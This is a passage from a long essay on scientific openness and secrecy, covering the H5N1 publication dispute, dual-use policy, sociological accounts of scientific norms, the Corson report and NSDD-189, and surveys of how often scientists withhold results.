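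Vincent Racaniello, a virologist at Columbia University, wanted full publication. He objected that experiments in ferrets don't predict what will happen in people, and that adapting the virus to ferrets might even have made it less harmful to humans. He also argued that the best experiments often come from "scientific unknowns" who bring a fresh view to a problem, and that a system that gave the details only to approved experts would shut such people out.

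Scientists also disagreed about how deadly H5N1 was. Peter Palese thought the commonly cited death rate was much too high because it left out people who were infected but didn't become seriously ill. Michael Osterholm and Nicholas Kelley defended estimates of 30 to 80 per cent. This disagreement makes it harder to treat the dispute over publication as a test of values, because a scientist who thought the virus fairly mild could favor publication without caring more about openness than the board did.

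In early 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in experiments that might make H5N1 more transmissible. It lasted more than eight months according to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, and about a year according to Rappert's *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (2014). The pause delayed new experiments but did not commit anyone to withhold results they already had. It also put scientists competing for credit at little disadvantage, since their main rivals were stopping at the same time.

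### The board changes its mind

In February 2012 the authors presented unpublished data at a World Health Organization meeting. The meeting favoured publishing both papers in full once the scientists had worked out how to explain them to the public. The authors revised their manuscripts, and the American board, NSABB, met again on 29 and 30 March. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full. The members voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

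The majority of twelve and the minority of six disagreed about what Fouchier's paper would make possible. The majority thought the viruses it described did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, so nobody could soon misuse the information. The minority thought they appeared to be both. The majority expected the findings to help health officials watch for dangerous strains, but the minority replied that natural viruses might evolve differently and that the laboratory mutations could distract attention from more important ones. The majority also worried that other countries would see the United States as withholding information useful for public health and would then cooperate less.

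The majority reversed their position mainly because they had changed their estimates of the danger and of the benefits of publication. They still wanted to keep out of the paper any additional information that would help someone make a virus that was both lethal and airborne. Members on both sides called for a secure way to share sensitive findings with people who needed them.

The board members' conduct is better evidence than Fouchier's and Kawaoka's of whether danger weakens scientists' commitment to openness. Fouchier and Kawaoka had reasons of both principle and self-interest to publish, since they could expect a great deal of credit for papers in two of the most prestigious journals. The board members had no such papers at stake, and in December they unanimously recommended withholding the methods. They tried to limit the secrecy to hazardous details and gave their reasons, roughly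 as we would expect of scientists who valued openness but recognized a competing duty. They may also have wanted to protect their profession. Rappert notes that some earlier advocates of restraint had warned that governments would impose harsh controls if scientists did not act first.

### The Dutch export licence

The US health secretary accepted the board's new advice in April, and *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May. Fouchier had to wait because the Dutch government treated publishing his methods as an export, and European rules required permission to export goods and knowledge that could contribute to biological weapons. The Dutch health minister told parliament in a letter of 7 March that Fouchier would need a permit to send the details outside the European Union (CIDRAP, *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study*, 2012).

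Fouchier first resisted, then applied for an export licence under protest. According to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), he could otherwise have faced up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000. He received the licence in late April, and *Science* published his paper on 22 June. Many scientists called the requirement censorship. The European Society for Virology (2015) pointed out that it was still unclear whether he could have published in a European journal without a licence.

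Fouchier's employer, Erasmus, kept contesting the permit requirement after the paper had appeared. A district court ruled for the government in September 2013, which meant that similar Dutch studies would need permits too. In the summer of 2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling because Fouchier had already applied for a permit and received one, so the lower court should not have heard the case. This left the question of principle unresolved. Erasmus had nothing more to gain for the original paper, so its persistence suggests some attachment to the freedom to publish, but it also had a practical interest in sparing its virologists from needing permits for future studies.

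### The cases that cause no controversy

The influenza papers were very unusual. In 2003, 32 editors, most of them at American journals, agreed to modify or reject papers whose potential harm outweighed their benefits. Rappert reports that editors of the American Society for Microbiology's journals sent only three of 16,000 later manuscripts for extra security review. Between 2005 and 2008 the publisher of *Nature* received 74,000 biological submissions, flagged 28 as open to misuse and rejected none for that reason.

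Very little biology may be dangerous enough to withhold, but editors may also not be looking very hard for it. *One Study, Two Paths* describes a survey of 400 life-science journals by the bioethicist David Resnik and his colleagues. Of the 155 journals that replied, only 7.7 per cent had a written policy on "dual-use" research, which has legitimate purposes but could also help someone do harm. One editor had handled such papers without having heard the term.

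Scientists may also remove sensitive material before an editor sees it. Famous disputes can't show how often this happens, because they begin when an author wants to publish and somebody else objects. A biologist who quietly drops a project or leaves a method out of a talk causes no dispute. If we judged biologists only by their public controversies, we would overestimate how often they insist on publishing and miss the dangerous papers that editors printed without noticing the danger.

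In 2007, the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) joined the National Research Council in sending a questionnaire to some of the life scientists among its members. The press release *Survey samples life scientists' views on 'dual use' research and bioterrorism* (2009) says that some respondents had ended collaborations, decided against projects or not communicated results without any guideline or government order to do so, and that there were more of them than the committee behind the report had expected. Many of these precautions came before publication, so editors and advisory boards would never have seen them.

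Only the decision not to communicate results counts as withholding under the openness norm. The low response rate makes it hard to say how common any of these precautions were. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 biologists receive a questionnaire, 250 return it, and 50 of those say they have changed their work because of the danger. That is 20 per cent of respondents, but it could be as little as 5 per cent of everyone asked if the 750 who did not reply had never thought about misuse. The true share could also be higher than 20 per cent, since people who hide results may not want to answer questions about it.

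The committee's chair, Ronald Atlas, thought the respondents might have been acting responsibly or might have been overreacting, for instance by excluding foreigners from their laboratories. Respondents were more willing to accept certification of researchers and limits on access to dangerous organisms than any control over scientific knowledge. Certification would have inconvenienced them too, so their answers suggest that they particularly disliked restricting knowledge. Most also favoured a code of conduct from their professional societies, but only a minority wanted more federal oversight.

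Burkbank, Wijesinha Rose and colleagues (2008), in *Education and Outreach in the Life Sciences*, found less resistance to secrecy among 47 people at US national laboratories. Roughly equal numbers agreed and disagreed that restricting publication would reduce the threat to national security, while 46 per cent thought classifying findings would reduce it and 31 per cent did not. Few had changed their own research. The sample was tiny and came from institutions where classified work is familiar, and respondents could think secrecy effective without approving of it.

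Many biologists may not think about how others could misuse their results. For *Unmet Expectations*, Greene, Relman and Palmer (2025) surveyed researchers at one American university in early 2022 and analysed 127 responses. Of the participants asked about the risk that others would misuse published results, 93 per cent agreed at least slightly that they had an unofficial responsibility to consider it. Yet the most common answer among students, postdoctoral researchers and staff was that they never or almost never considered it for their own laboratory's work. Most participants worked with fairly harmless organisms, which partly excuses them.

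Participants also expected the risk to become harder to address as a project went on. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the burden of addressing it at 2.39 during design and 3.29 during writing and publication. A scientist who stops with a finished paper may lose years of work and the credit for it, rather than just the idea she would have lost at the design stage, so she has a selfish reason to judge the result safe. This may help explain why many of the precautions in the 2007 survey came early.

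### Warning colleagues about mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) about mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes made from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. Two of the scientists explain in Think Global Health's *Mirror Life* that such bacteria could resist many of the body's immune defences and might be possible to make within 10 to 30 years. Some of the group had spent years working towards this technology.

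Unlike Szilard, who had wanted fission researchers to keep quiet, these scientists publicized the danger. *Biological risk from the mirror world*, an online commentary on the article, argues that people can avoid the danger only if they all know about it. Secrecy would have left other laboratories free to pursue the same goal in ignorance. A public warning might give somebody the idea of doing harm, but the technology was at least a decade away. Like Berg's group, the scientists set limits on what researchers should make but not on what they should share. The members who had hoped to create mirror life sacrificed that ambition, but they did not have to stop publishing.

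### Keeping pathogen data from AI models

Some developers of biological AI models, which learn from DNA sequences much as chatbots learn from text, have chosen not to train them on data about viruses. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) attributes this to worry about releasing such capabilities. These developers are choosing not to create a capability rather than concealing one they have, and the resulting model may be safer to release openly. But if the viral data remain online, someone else can train a released model further on them.

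That weakness has led some biologists to propose restricting the data. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* calls on governments, funders and other organizations to limit access to a narrow set of pathogen data, and *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* sorts such data into five levels. The main concern is data linking a virus's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads. Axios reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed the framework, but according to the proposals, the researchers endorsed a general call for data controls at a meeting marking Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) similarly recommends checks on who may use the riskier AI models.

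Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, who also signed the mirror-life warning, told Axios that legitimate researchers should have access but that nobody should post such data where downloads are untraceable. This resembles what the influenza board wanted in 2012. Such a restriction would withhold useful information from the public, although its supporters want most biological data to stay open. Supporters at well-known universities would probably qualify for access, so endorsing the restriction may require less sacrifice from them than from the unknown scientists whom Racaniello wanted to protect.

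Even sympathetic readers have doubts about the proposals. In *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia researcher who praised both proposals asked how the data rules would have worked early in that outbreak. Under the data framework, governments would regularly reassess any restrictions, but in a new epidemic researchers might need the data within days.

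## What the texts of scientists' arguments against secrecy show

When scientists argue in public against secrecy, they also describe science. The atomic scientists of 1945 described physics as knowledge that no government could keep to itself, and Racaniello described virology as a field in which an unknown researcher might do the best experiment. Some sociologists treat such descriptions as evidence about scientists. They ask what view of science an argument relies on, whom the speaker hoped to persuade, and what he stood to keep or gain. They then look for cases where the same people described science differently to another audience.

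### Norms as a vocabulary

In *Norms and ideology in science* (1976), the British sociologist Michael Mulkay argued that Merton's norms are better understood as a vocabulary scientists use to describe, justify and criticize what they and their colleagues do, rather than as rules that govern their behaviour.

One of his reasons was that scientists also have a vocabulary for defending secrecy. Ian Mitroff, who studied lunar scientists, found that secrecy could also be seen as serving science. It helped researchers avoid disputes over priority and let them check their results without risking the credit. Even attempted theft could be useful, because it confirmed to researchers that their findings were valuable.

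Mulkay's other reason was that he counted a norm as institutionalized only if people who conform to it are regularly rewarded, and he found little sign of this in science. Research papers follow an impersonal style that hides how their authors behaved, and scientists have every reason to use a sound result whoever produced it. A secretive researcher with a good finding should therefore be rewarded about as much as a generous one.

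His main example was a quarrel over pulsars, objects in space that emit regular pulses of radio waves. When radio astronomers at Cambridge published the first paper on them in 1968, competitors accused them of delaying publication, releasing too little data for others to follow up, and keeping the news even from colleagues in neighbouring laboratories. The Cambridge group replied that researchers may withhold information that would let others get ahead of them, and that they need time to check their work. They also argued that an important result should benefit the reputation and funding of the group that found it, that a young research student deserved protection for a first achievement, and that the press might have misrepresented the discovery. Some participants denied any undue delay.

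Each side appealed to the principles that suited it, and the Cambridge group got its way because it controlled the data. Six years later, two of its members received a Nobel Prize based partly on the discovery. Mulkay took this as a sign that conforming to the norms does not affect scientific rewards.

This is a very demanding test for a norm. By Merton's definition, disapproval and conscience matter as well as prizes, and the Cambridge astronomers met a good deal of disapproval and evidently felt they had to answer it. Those who denied any undue delay seem to have accepted that such a delay would have been wrong. The quarrel does show, however, that scientists can find a respectable principle for almost anything they want to do with their data, so their stated principles are a poor guide to their conduct.

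Mulkay also argued that scientists use both vocabularies among themselves, but that leading scientists mostly use the one Merton described when they talk to politicians and the public. He drew on the historian George Daniels, who found that American scientists before the Civil War had promoted their work as useful, egalitarian or good for religion. From the 1870s, many American scientists began to say that science deserved support for its own sake. At the time, they wanted government money without the government's usual control over how recipients spend it.

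Mulkay called the resulting image of science an ideology, meaning that it was misleadingly incomplete and served scientists' interests. If he was right, the writings of eminent scientists that Merton relied on may show only how those scientists wanted outsiders to see them.

### Boundary-work

The American sociologist Thomas Gieryn developed this suggestion into a way of analysing particular texts. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983), he used the term "boundary-work" for attributing selected characteristics to science to set it apart from some other activity. Scientists do this to extend their authority, to exclude rivals as amateurs or frauds, or to protect their independence.

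John Tyndall, a physicist who gave popular lectures at the Royal Institution in Victorian London, had to distinguish science from both religion and mechanics. The clergy had more authority than scientists, and many people credited engineers and mechanics, rather than scientists, with the Industrial Revolution. Tyndall emphasized science's useful facts when he contrasted it with religion, and abstract theory pursued for its own sake when he contrasted it with mechanics.

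Sociologists had two main explanations for such inconsistent descriptions. According to strain theories, an ideology helps people cope with conflicting demands. For example, a business leader whose job conflicts with the wider society's values may talk about business in a way that makes the conflict easier to live with. According to interest theories, an ideology is a weapon in a group's struggle for power or money.

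Gieryn combined them. Scientists face real conflicts, such as the one between originality and humility that troubled Darwin, and science is both practical and theoretical. Scientists therefore have several partly true descriptions of their work, and their interests guide which one they present in public. On this account, a scientist who praises openness before a congressional committee may believe what she says, but we should still ask why she chose to say it there.

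### The Corson report

Gieryn's most relevant example comes from the Cold War. Reagan administration officials worried that the Soviet Union was using American research to strengthen its armed forces. In August 1982 the Defense Department blocked about 150 of the 626 papers scheduled for an optical engineering meeting in San Diego. None was classified, but the government had paid for the research, some of it had potential military uses in laser communication, and scientists from the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe were attending.

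The following month a panel of the National Academy of Sciences published a report on whether open scientific communication was helping America's adversaries. Its chairman was Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell University. Gieryn found four arguments in the Corson report:

- Science has a core of basic research, mostly in universities, that aims at knowledge for its own sake. Scientists who publish it are sharing theories and observations, not recipes for making equipment.
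- This core had contributed very little to Soviet military strength. The Soviets obtained American technology mainly by buying it legally, by spying, and through companies and individuals who broke trade laws.
- Controls would do harm. They would drive scientists away from militarily sensitive subjects, cut Americans off from fields in which Soviet scientists were strong, make errors harder to catch, and slow innovation.
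- More money and better facilities for scientists would protect the country better than controls. The panel called this "security by accomplishment", as opposed to "security through secrecy".

The panel's first and last arguments are in tension. It described basic research as remote from weapons when it wanted the government to leave universities alone, but as a foundation of American military and industrial strength when it wanted more support for research. It also said that the distinction between basic and applied research was becoming less relevant in many fields. Gieryn thought the ambiguity was useful because scientists wanted both independence and public money, and the administration was proposing to cut the National Science Foundation's budget.

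He accepted that the two claims need not contradict each other, since basic knowledge can lead to military products in time. In the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), the panel seriously doubted that the Soviets could gain much direct military benefit from open science "in the near term". If American companies could turn a published result into equipment years before Soviet factories did, publishing it would do little immediate harm and might still help the United States stay ahead. This was reasonable to believe about the Soviet Union in 1982, but it would not hold against a rival with equally good factories.

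The panel also made concessions that Gieryn hardly discussed. It recommended that the government consider classifying research it had funded if the work would demonstrably lead to military products soon. It identified "gray areas", in which a technology met four criteria but did not warrant classification. According to Physics Today's *Making waves* (1987), the panel thought the government might reasonably impose some controls there, preferably in research contracts.

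One of the four criteria required that the United States be the only source of the information, or that any other possible sources be friendly countries with equally secure controls. The panel had in effect turned the no-secret argument into a test that allowed secrecy to be considered only where it might work. Scientists who wanted only independence had little reason to offer such a test, except to appear reasonable.

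The report also can't be read simply as the views of scientists, because the panel included people from industry and government and the Defense Department had co-sponsored the study. It may be better evidence of what all the panel's members could accept than of what university researchers valued.

Outsiders also could not fully check the central factual claim in the panel's defence of open communication. The government had given the panel's members secret intelligence, and they wrote a classified version of one part of their findings. They said that the published report fully reflected the main thrust of their findings. That may well be true, but readers without security clearance had to take it partly on trust.

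### Reagan's directive and its exception

Scientists did not immediately get what they wanted. Gieryn noted that by February 1983 the administration was reviewing how to control unclassified but militarily sensitive papers. Officials also kept dozens of unclassified papers out of conferences that foreigners attended. In September 1985, however, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189, the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985).

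The directive covers federally funded "fundamental research", defined as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. It excludes proprietary research and industrial development, whose results are ordinarily restricted. The products of fundamental research are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, an agency has to classify the work and should consider doing so before awarding the grant.

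This boundary differs from the Corson panel's because it depends on whether researchers in the field normally publish, so it can protect applied research. Dasgupta and David later distinguished science from technology in much the same way. The definition is somewhat circular, since it protects publication where publication is already customary, but it is easier to apply than a distinction between pure and practical knowledge.

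The Physics Today editorial *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* (1985) called the policy a milestone and observed that the scientific community had "fought hard" for it. Others were more cautious. The directive forbids restrictions on unclassified fundamental research "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", and the president's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, sent it out with a memorandum reminding agencies that they could still use those statutes to control unclassified information. Rosemary Chalk's *Continuing debate over science and secrecy* (1986) reported that academics were relieved by the directive, but that a closer reading revealed a loophole. In October 1986 the next adviser, John Poindexter, issued a policy calling for new controls on "sensitive" but unclassified information in computer databases.

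The directive gives some support to the Corson panel's factual claim. It cites the panel and repeats that open communication of fundamental research was only a minor source of the technology reaching the Soviet Union. The administration had been trying to restrict publication, so it had good reason to dispute this if it could. But it may simply have borrowed the panel's conclusion. It also added that Soviet-bloc intelligence services regarded American university and federal research as a "small but significant" target.

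One science-policy scholar wrote in 1985 that secrecy in science had become "a negotiable behavior". Some scientists took this as an article of faith and others deplored it. Merton had assumed that a democracy would support open science, so sociologists who followed him paid little attention to pressure from outside the profession. In the 1980s that pressure came from an elected government, and the scientists and officials who responded to it bargained openly over which research to protect.

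The directive is still in force. The Defense Department reaffirmed it in 2008, after complaints that its agencies had restricted unclassified research following the attacks of September 2001, and again in 2010. According to Mondaq's *Fundamental Research, National Security, And The Quiet Shift Facing Universities*, American export rules follow the same principle. Researchers who intend to publish can generally work with foreign colleagues without an export licence, but they may lose this exemption if they accept security or commercial restrictions on their results. A university that insists on the right to publish is also protecting its freedom to employ foreign students and staff, so its insistence has become weaker evidence that it opposes secrecy on principle.

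Recent pressure has mainly concerned researchers' choice of collaborators. Congress passed a statute, as the directive's exception allows, barring the Defense Department from funding universities' fundamental research in collaboration with foreign institutions on an official list, most of them Chinese. On 17 August 2026 the department ordered universities to audit their links with listed institutions and other foreign organizations, as described in Mondaq's *The Pentagon Gives 30 Universities Two Weeks To Audit And Report* (2026). The universities' eligibility for future research money was at risk. The American Council on Education objected that the department had implied wrongdoing without evidence.

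All 30 universities nevertheless complied. The department's statement, which The St. Kitts Nevis Observer republished as *Department of War Announces Research Security Mitigation Results From Academic Institutions*, reports more than 80 "termination-related actions". Some were precautionary and involved organizations that were not on the list. Anyone who read only the published objections would have expected more resistance. These institutions gave up some of their openness quickly when their funding depended on it, although ending a collaboration is not the same as suppressing a result.

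### What texts reveal about motives

Gieryn wrote that nobody could charge the Corson panel with "bad faith", because science is both pure and applied. He thought it too cynical to reduce what scientists say about science to illusions that serve their interests. An argument can suit the person who makes it and still be sincere and correct. For example, a doctor who wants a new clinic might tell the treasury that it will save money and tell patients that it will save lives. She may believe both claims, and both may be true.

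This limits how well the method can distinguish between the commitment and interest readings. Scientists who cared deeply about openness and scientists who cared only about their careers would both want to win the argument, so both would tell legislators whatever was likely to persuade them. We would expect either group to appeal to military strength, as the Corson panel did.

Interests are also easy to find after the fact. The Corson panel opposed most secrecy, and Gieryn explained this by scientists' interest in independence. The same interest explains why some biologists urged restraint as a way to avoid government controls. An interest that can explain both opposition to secrecy and acceptance of it doesn't predict much. A better test would be to predict how scientists' descriptions would differ between, for instance, a hearing on research budgets and one on export controls, and then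 compare what the same people said at each.

Documents from the 1980s also record some of what scientists and universities did. *Making waves* reports that when the government began excluding papers from conferences that decade, several professional societies protested but a few adopted a kind of self-censorship. The Corson panel observed that most universities would not undertake classified work and that some would do so only off campus. These universities were turning down money, which is better evidence of commitment to openness than anything the panel wrote in its favour. But they also had practical reasons, since a student would struggle to build an academic career on a classified thesis.

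Published arguments are least informative about the everyday decisions that scientists never have to defend in public. The sociologist Stephen Hilgartner, who spent years observing such decisions among genome researchers, found that they controlled which data and materials to release, to whom, when and on what terms, and rarely faced a simple choice between openness and secrecy. A laboratory could share generously with a collaborator while keeping a competitor waiting. A scientist who works this way can truthfully tell a journalist or a legislator that her laboratory shares its data.

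## Surveys of how often scientists withhold results and why

The everyday choices that Hilgartner observed leave few documents behind. To find out how common withholding is, other researchers have asked scientists directly, in long interviews and in questionnaires sent to thousands of people.

### The moon scientists

From 1969 to 1972, Ian Mitroff interviewed scientists who were studying the moon during the Apollo landings. AIP's archive guide, *Ian I. Mitroff interviews with lunar scientists* (2008), records 271 interviews. In *Norms and Counter-Norms in a Select Group of the Apollo Moon Scientists* (1974), Mitroff described 42 of the most prestigious people working on the lunar rocks. He built on Merton and Elinor Barber's idea that institutions can hold people to conflicting norms, and proposed a set of counter-norms for science, including secrecy as the counter-norm to the norm of communism.

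Mitroff made a stronger case for secrecy than Mulkay, who later cited its practical benefits. Mitroff doubted that science could have arisen if scientists had followed only Merton's norms, and he thought each norm needed an opposing norm to restrain it. On this view, a scientist is following a rule of her profession when she keeps a result quiet until she has checked it.

If secrecy is a counter-norm, colleagues should sometimes accept it, and *For Money or Glory?* describes a case in which some did. In the late 1980s, physicists were racing to find better superconductors, materials that carry electric current without resistance. Paul Chu submitted two papers that listed ytterbium (Yb) instead of yttrium (Y) in a key formula. News of the discovery leaked with the wrong formula, and Chu corrected it just before the papers appeared. Some people who had followed the false formula accused him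 of planting it to mislead competitors. Chu said it was an honest mistake. Others in the field said they would understand a scientist who did it deliberately with so much at stake, but Chu's denial suggests that he didn't expect everyone to be so tolerant.

The scientists Mitroff interviewed were eminent and competing for the same scarce rocks, so they may have been more secretive than most scientists. We also cannot determine how common secrecy is from interviews with 42 of them.

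### Feeling safe to talk

The sociologist Warren Hagstrom had already surveyed a much larger group in 1966. He sent a questionnaire to a random sample of mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists at American universities with graduate programmes, and telephoned those who did not reply. He received 1,947 responses (89 per cent). In *Competition in Science* (1974), he reported on their fear of being "anticipated", an older word for scooped. He also asked whether they would "feel quite safe" discussing their current research with people doing similar work elsewhere. They could answer that they felt safe with all others, most, or only a few they could trust.

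Wei Hong and John Walsh compared Hagstrom's results in three fields with a 1998 survey that used very similar questions. The share of scientists who did not feel safe with everyone had risen from 55 to 87 per cent among experimental biologists, from 48 to 64 per cent among physicists and from 45 to 55 per cent among mathematicians.

Across the three fields, the share rose from 49 to 72 per cent. This slightly exaggerates the change, because biologists made up 30 per cent of the earlier group and 46 per cent of the later one. If the fields had kept their 1966 proportions, the later figure would have been about 69 per cent. The figure for biologists is also less alarming than it sounds, because it includes people who felt safe with most of their colleagues. Judging by the biologists' average score, about 70 per cent said in 1998 that they felt safe with most colleagues, and only about 16 per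 cent said they did not feel safe.

Hong and Walsh associated the increase in secrecy with growing competition. That fits the biologists, among whom the share at least slightly concerned about being anticipated rose from 63 per cent in 1966 to 81 per cent in 1998. But physicists also became more guarded, although their concern hardly changed (68 per cent in 1966 and 67 per cent in 1998). Something other than competition may have made physicists more cautious, or the 1966 and 1998 samples may have differed. Only 51 per cent of the scientists approached in 1998 responded, and Hong and Walsh used 202 of the responses after excluding sociologists and people in industry.

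### Refusals and delays

Scientists who feel unsafe sharing results may still share them, so other surveys asked about conduct. *Withholding Research Results in Academic Life Science* (Blumenthal 1997) reports a survey of American life-science faculty with a 64 per cent response rate. Of the respondents, 19.8 per cent had delayed a publication by more than six months, and 9 per cent had refused to share results with other university scientists. Blumenthal and his colleagues concluded that withholding was not widespread but was more common among the most productive and entrepreneurial faculty.

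Eric Campbell of Massachusetts General Hospital and his colleagues then surveyed scientists at the 100 universities that received the most money from the National Institutes of Health. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Study examines data withholding in academic genetics* (2002), 1,240 geneticists and 600 other life scientists responded. Campbell's group asked about requests for information, data or materials related to published findings. Authors have less excuse for refusing these requests, because they have already received credit for the discovery. Even so, 47 per cent of the geneticists who had made such requests had been refused at least once in three years.

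Yet scientists refused only about 10 per cent of all requests, according to the summary of the study in *For Money or Glory?*, and only about 12 per cent of respondents reported refusing any. These numbers are compatible. If each request has a 10 per cent chance of being refused, a geneticist who makes six requests has a 47 per cent chance of at least one refusal (1 − 0.9⁶). A few scientists with sought-after materials could also turn away many people. But some respondents probably forgot their own refusals or chose not to report them.

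Younger researchers also reported unsuccessful requests more often than they reported refusing one. *Data withholding and the next generation of scientists* describes a 2003 survey of 1,077 doctoral students and postdoctoral fellows in the life sciences. Twenty-three per cent had asked for something related to published research and not received it, while 7.9 per cent had refused such a request themselves. Trainees receive few requests, which may explain much of the difference.

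A few years after Campbell's survey, Walsh and colleagues found that scientists refused 18 per cent of requests for research materials. This may not be a sign of growing secrecy, because materials usually cost more to share than information does.

### Silence before publication

Scientists have more to lose by sharing results before publication than after. American Scientist's *Sharing in Science* (2002) reports that about 30 per cent of university geneticists had withheld results from other academics before publication at least once in three years. The survey's response rate was 64.5 per cent. HealthDay's *Secrecy Becoming Common in Scientific Research* reports that a 2006 paper by Blumenthal and others gave higher figures of 44 per cent for geneticists and 32 per cent for other life scientists.

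The populations and numbers of respondents in these two publications closely match those in Campbell's, so all three seem to draw on the same survey and should not count as independent findings. Differences in the questions probably explain the gap between 30 and 44 per cent. ScienceBlog's *Studies examine withholding of scientific data among researchers, trainees* (2006) explains that the higher figures came from asking about particular occasions, such as leaving unpublished information out of a conversation or a seminar. People tend to remember more when a question names the occasion.

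In the 2018 survey by Thursby and colleagues, 67 per cent of respondents had disclosed results before publication. The share ranged from 43 per cent in computer science to 78 per cent in mathematics, according to Georgia Tech's *Letting the Cat Out of the Bag*. Respondents counted as disclosing if they had done so for at least one study, according to Physics World's *Most researchers disclose their results before publication*. These results look more encouraging than the earlier survey's, but the two surveys classify people differently. A geneticist who hid one result and shared ten would count as a withholder in the earlier survey and a discloser in this one.

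| Form of withholding | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing requests | Life-science faculty (published 1997) | 9% had refused to share results |
| Refusing requests | Geneticists and other life scientists (published 2002) | About 12% had refused a request about published work; 47% of geneticists who made requests had met a refusal |
| Refusing requests | Life-science trainees (surveyed 2003) | 7.9% had refused a request about published work; 23% had met a refusal |
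| Delaying publication | Life-science faculty (published 1997) | 19.8% had delayed by more than six months |
| Silence before publication | Biologists, mathematicians and physicists (surveyed 1966) | 49% did not feel safe talking to all others in their area |
| Silence before publication | The same three fields (surveyed 1998) | 72% did not feel safe talking to all others in their area |
| Silence before publication | Geneticists (published 2002) | About 30% had withheld results at least once in three years |
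| Silence before publication | Researchers in nine fields (published 2018) | About 33% had not disclosed any results early |

Early disclosure also seldom happens at the start of a project. Fewer than 7 per cent of the researchers in the 2018 survey shared ideas at the first conceptual stage, while about 40 per cent typically shared a result once they were sure of it but before they submitted it. Many scientists who count as open therefore follow something like Mitroff's counter-norm of secrecy until they have checked their work.

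### The reasons scientists give

The geneticists in American Scientist's report who had withheld unpublished results mostly wanted to protect future papers. Sixty-seven per cent called protecting their own ability to publish "very important", and 75 per cent said the same of protecting their students' ability to publish. Only 21 per cent called agreements with industrial sponsors very important.

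Concern for students is an appealing reason for withholding results, and the Cambridge astronomers gave it in the pulsar dispute. A student who loses her thesis result to a larger laboratory may lose her career, so a supervisor could reasonably think he owes her more than he owes a competitor. But supervisors usually put their own names on their students' papers too, so researchers cannot tell from this survey answer whether a supervisor is protecting his student or himself.

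Fear of being scooped had some basis. Among geneticists who had shared results early, 35 per cent said someone had then scooped them, and 15 per cent said a student's work had suffered. But more of them, 52 per cent, said sharing had led to collaborations and new publications.

Competition can also make scientists disclose results. Researchers in the 2018 survey most often shared early to get feedback, but some wanted to claim credit before a rival did or to discourage others from working on the same problem. Those who shared least were the most worried about being scooped. Biomedical researchers interviewed for *How Do Scientists Define Openness?* also described a fear of scooping, which was more common in crowded fields, such as research on humans and animals, than in plant science. One researcher doubted that most basic scientists had much to fear, because only "a handful of people" could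 follow their work.

Scientists also withhold results because sharing takes effort. More than two-thirds of the geneticists said that the extra work was at least moderately important in deciding whether to share unpublished results. In Campbell's survey, effort and concern about publications were the main reasons for failing to share, and patents were far down the list. A biologist who doesn't find time to send out a cell line isn't necessarily trying to keep it secret, but she does treat sharing as less important than whatever she did instead.

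In Blumenthal's 1997 survey, scientists who had delayed publication most often gave patents as a reason, followed closely by scientific priority. Those who had refused to share results most often gave priority, followed by the expense or scarcity of the material. A survey that combined refusals and delays would not show this difference.

Industrial sponsors often write secrecy into their contracts. A 1999 survey of university licensing found that 32 per cent of sponsored research agreements allowed the sponsor to delay publication, by an average of 2.6 months, and that 58 per cent allowed information to be deleted from papers. If a scientist had another way to pay for the work, her decision to sign such a contract reveals more about her values than her later silence does.

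Danger hardly appears among the reasons for withholding results in these surveys, so the 2007 survey of AAAS members about misuse is valuable despite its low response rate.

### Which explanations hold up together

Scientists with industrial funding may also work in more competitive fields, so in a simple comparison, secrecy caused by competition could look like an effect of funding. Hong and Walsh tried to separate these influences with a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. They included competition, patents, industrial funding and industrial collaborators, as well as field, sex, seniority, publications and type of university.

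Competition was the strongest predictor. Each step up a four-point scale of concern about being scooped multiplied the odds of a more secretive answer by 2.2. For a scientist with an even chance of giving such an answer, one step would raise the chance to about 69 per cent. When Hong and Walsh analysed the fields separately, each step multiplied the odds by about 4.5 for biologists and 1.6 for mathematicians and physicists.

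This result is weak evidence because the two questions overlap. A physicist who is very worried that somebody will beat her to a result is unlikely to say she feels safe discussing it with everyone. Walsh and colleagues provide more persuasive evidence in other work, where they found that competition also predicted whether scientists withheld materials and unpublished data.

The evidence on industry is weaker. Scientists with industrial funding had 6.4 times the odds of giving a more secretive answer, but only about 5 per cent of the 202 scientists, or roughly ten people, had such funding. The difference was no longer statistically significant when Hong and Walsh filled in missing answers with estimates. Scientists with an industrial collaborator reported less secrecy, but there were very few of them too. Hong and Walsh suggest that companies want collaborators who are in touch with the rest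 of their field, whereas a laboratory that only takes a company's money may be working as its subcontractor.

Having applied for a patent made no difference to secrecy overall, although there was weak evidence of more secrecy among mathematicians and physicists who had applied. Blumenthal and Campbell did find more withholding among commercially active scientists. Their finding is probably the better guide for the life sciences, because they had many more respondents and counted a wider range of activities, including start-up companies and trade secrets.

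Another possible explanation for Blumenthal's finding that productive scientists withhold more is that they receive more requests. In Campbell's survey, people who received many requests were more likely to have refused one. A famous biologist who grants 95 of 100 requests has refused five people, but he may be no less willing to share than an obscure one who grants the only request he receives.

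All these surveys also compare different people at one time, so selection bias could explain the link between industrial money and secrecy.

### Their own conduct and everyone else's

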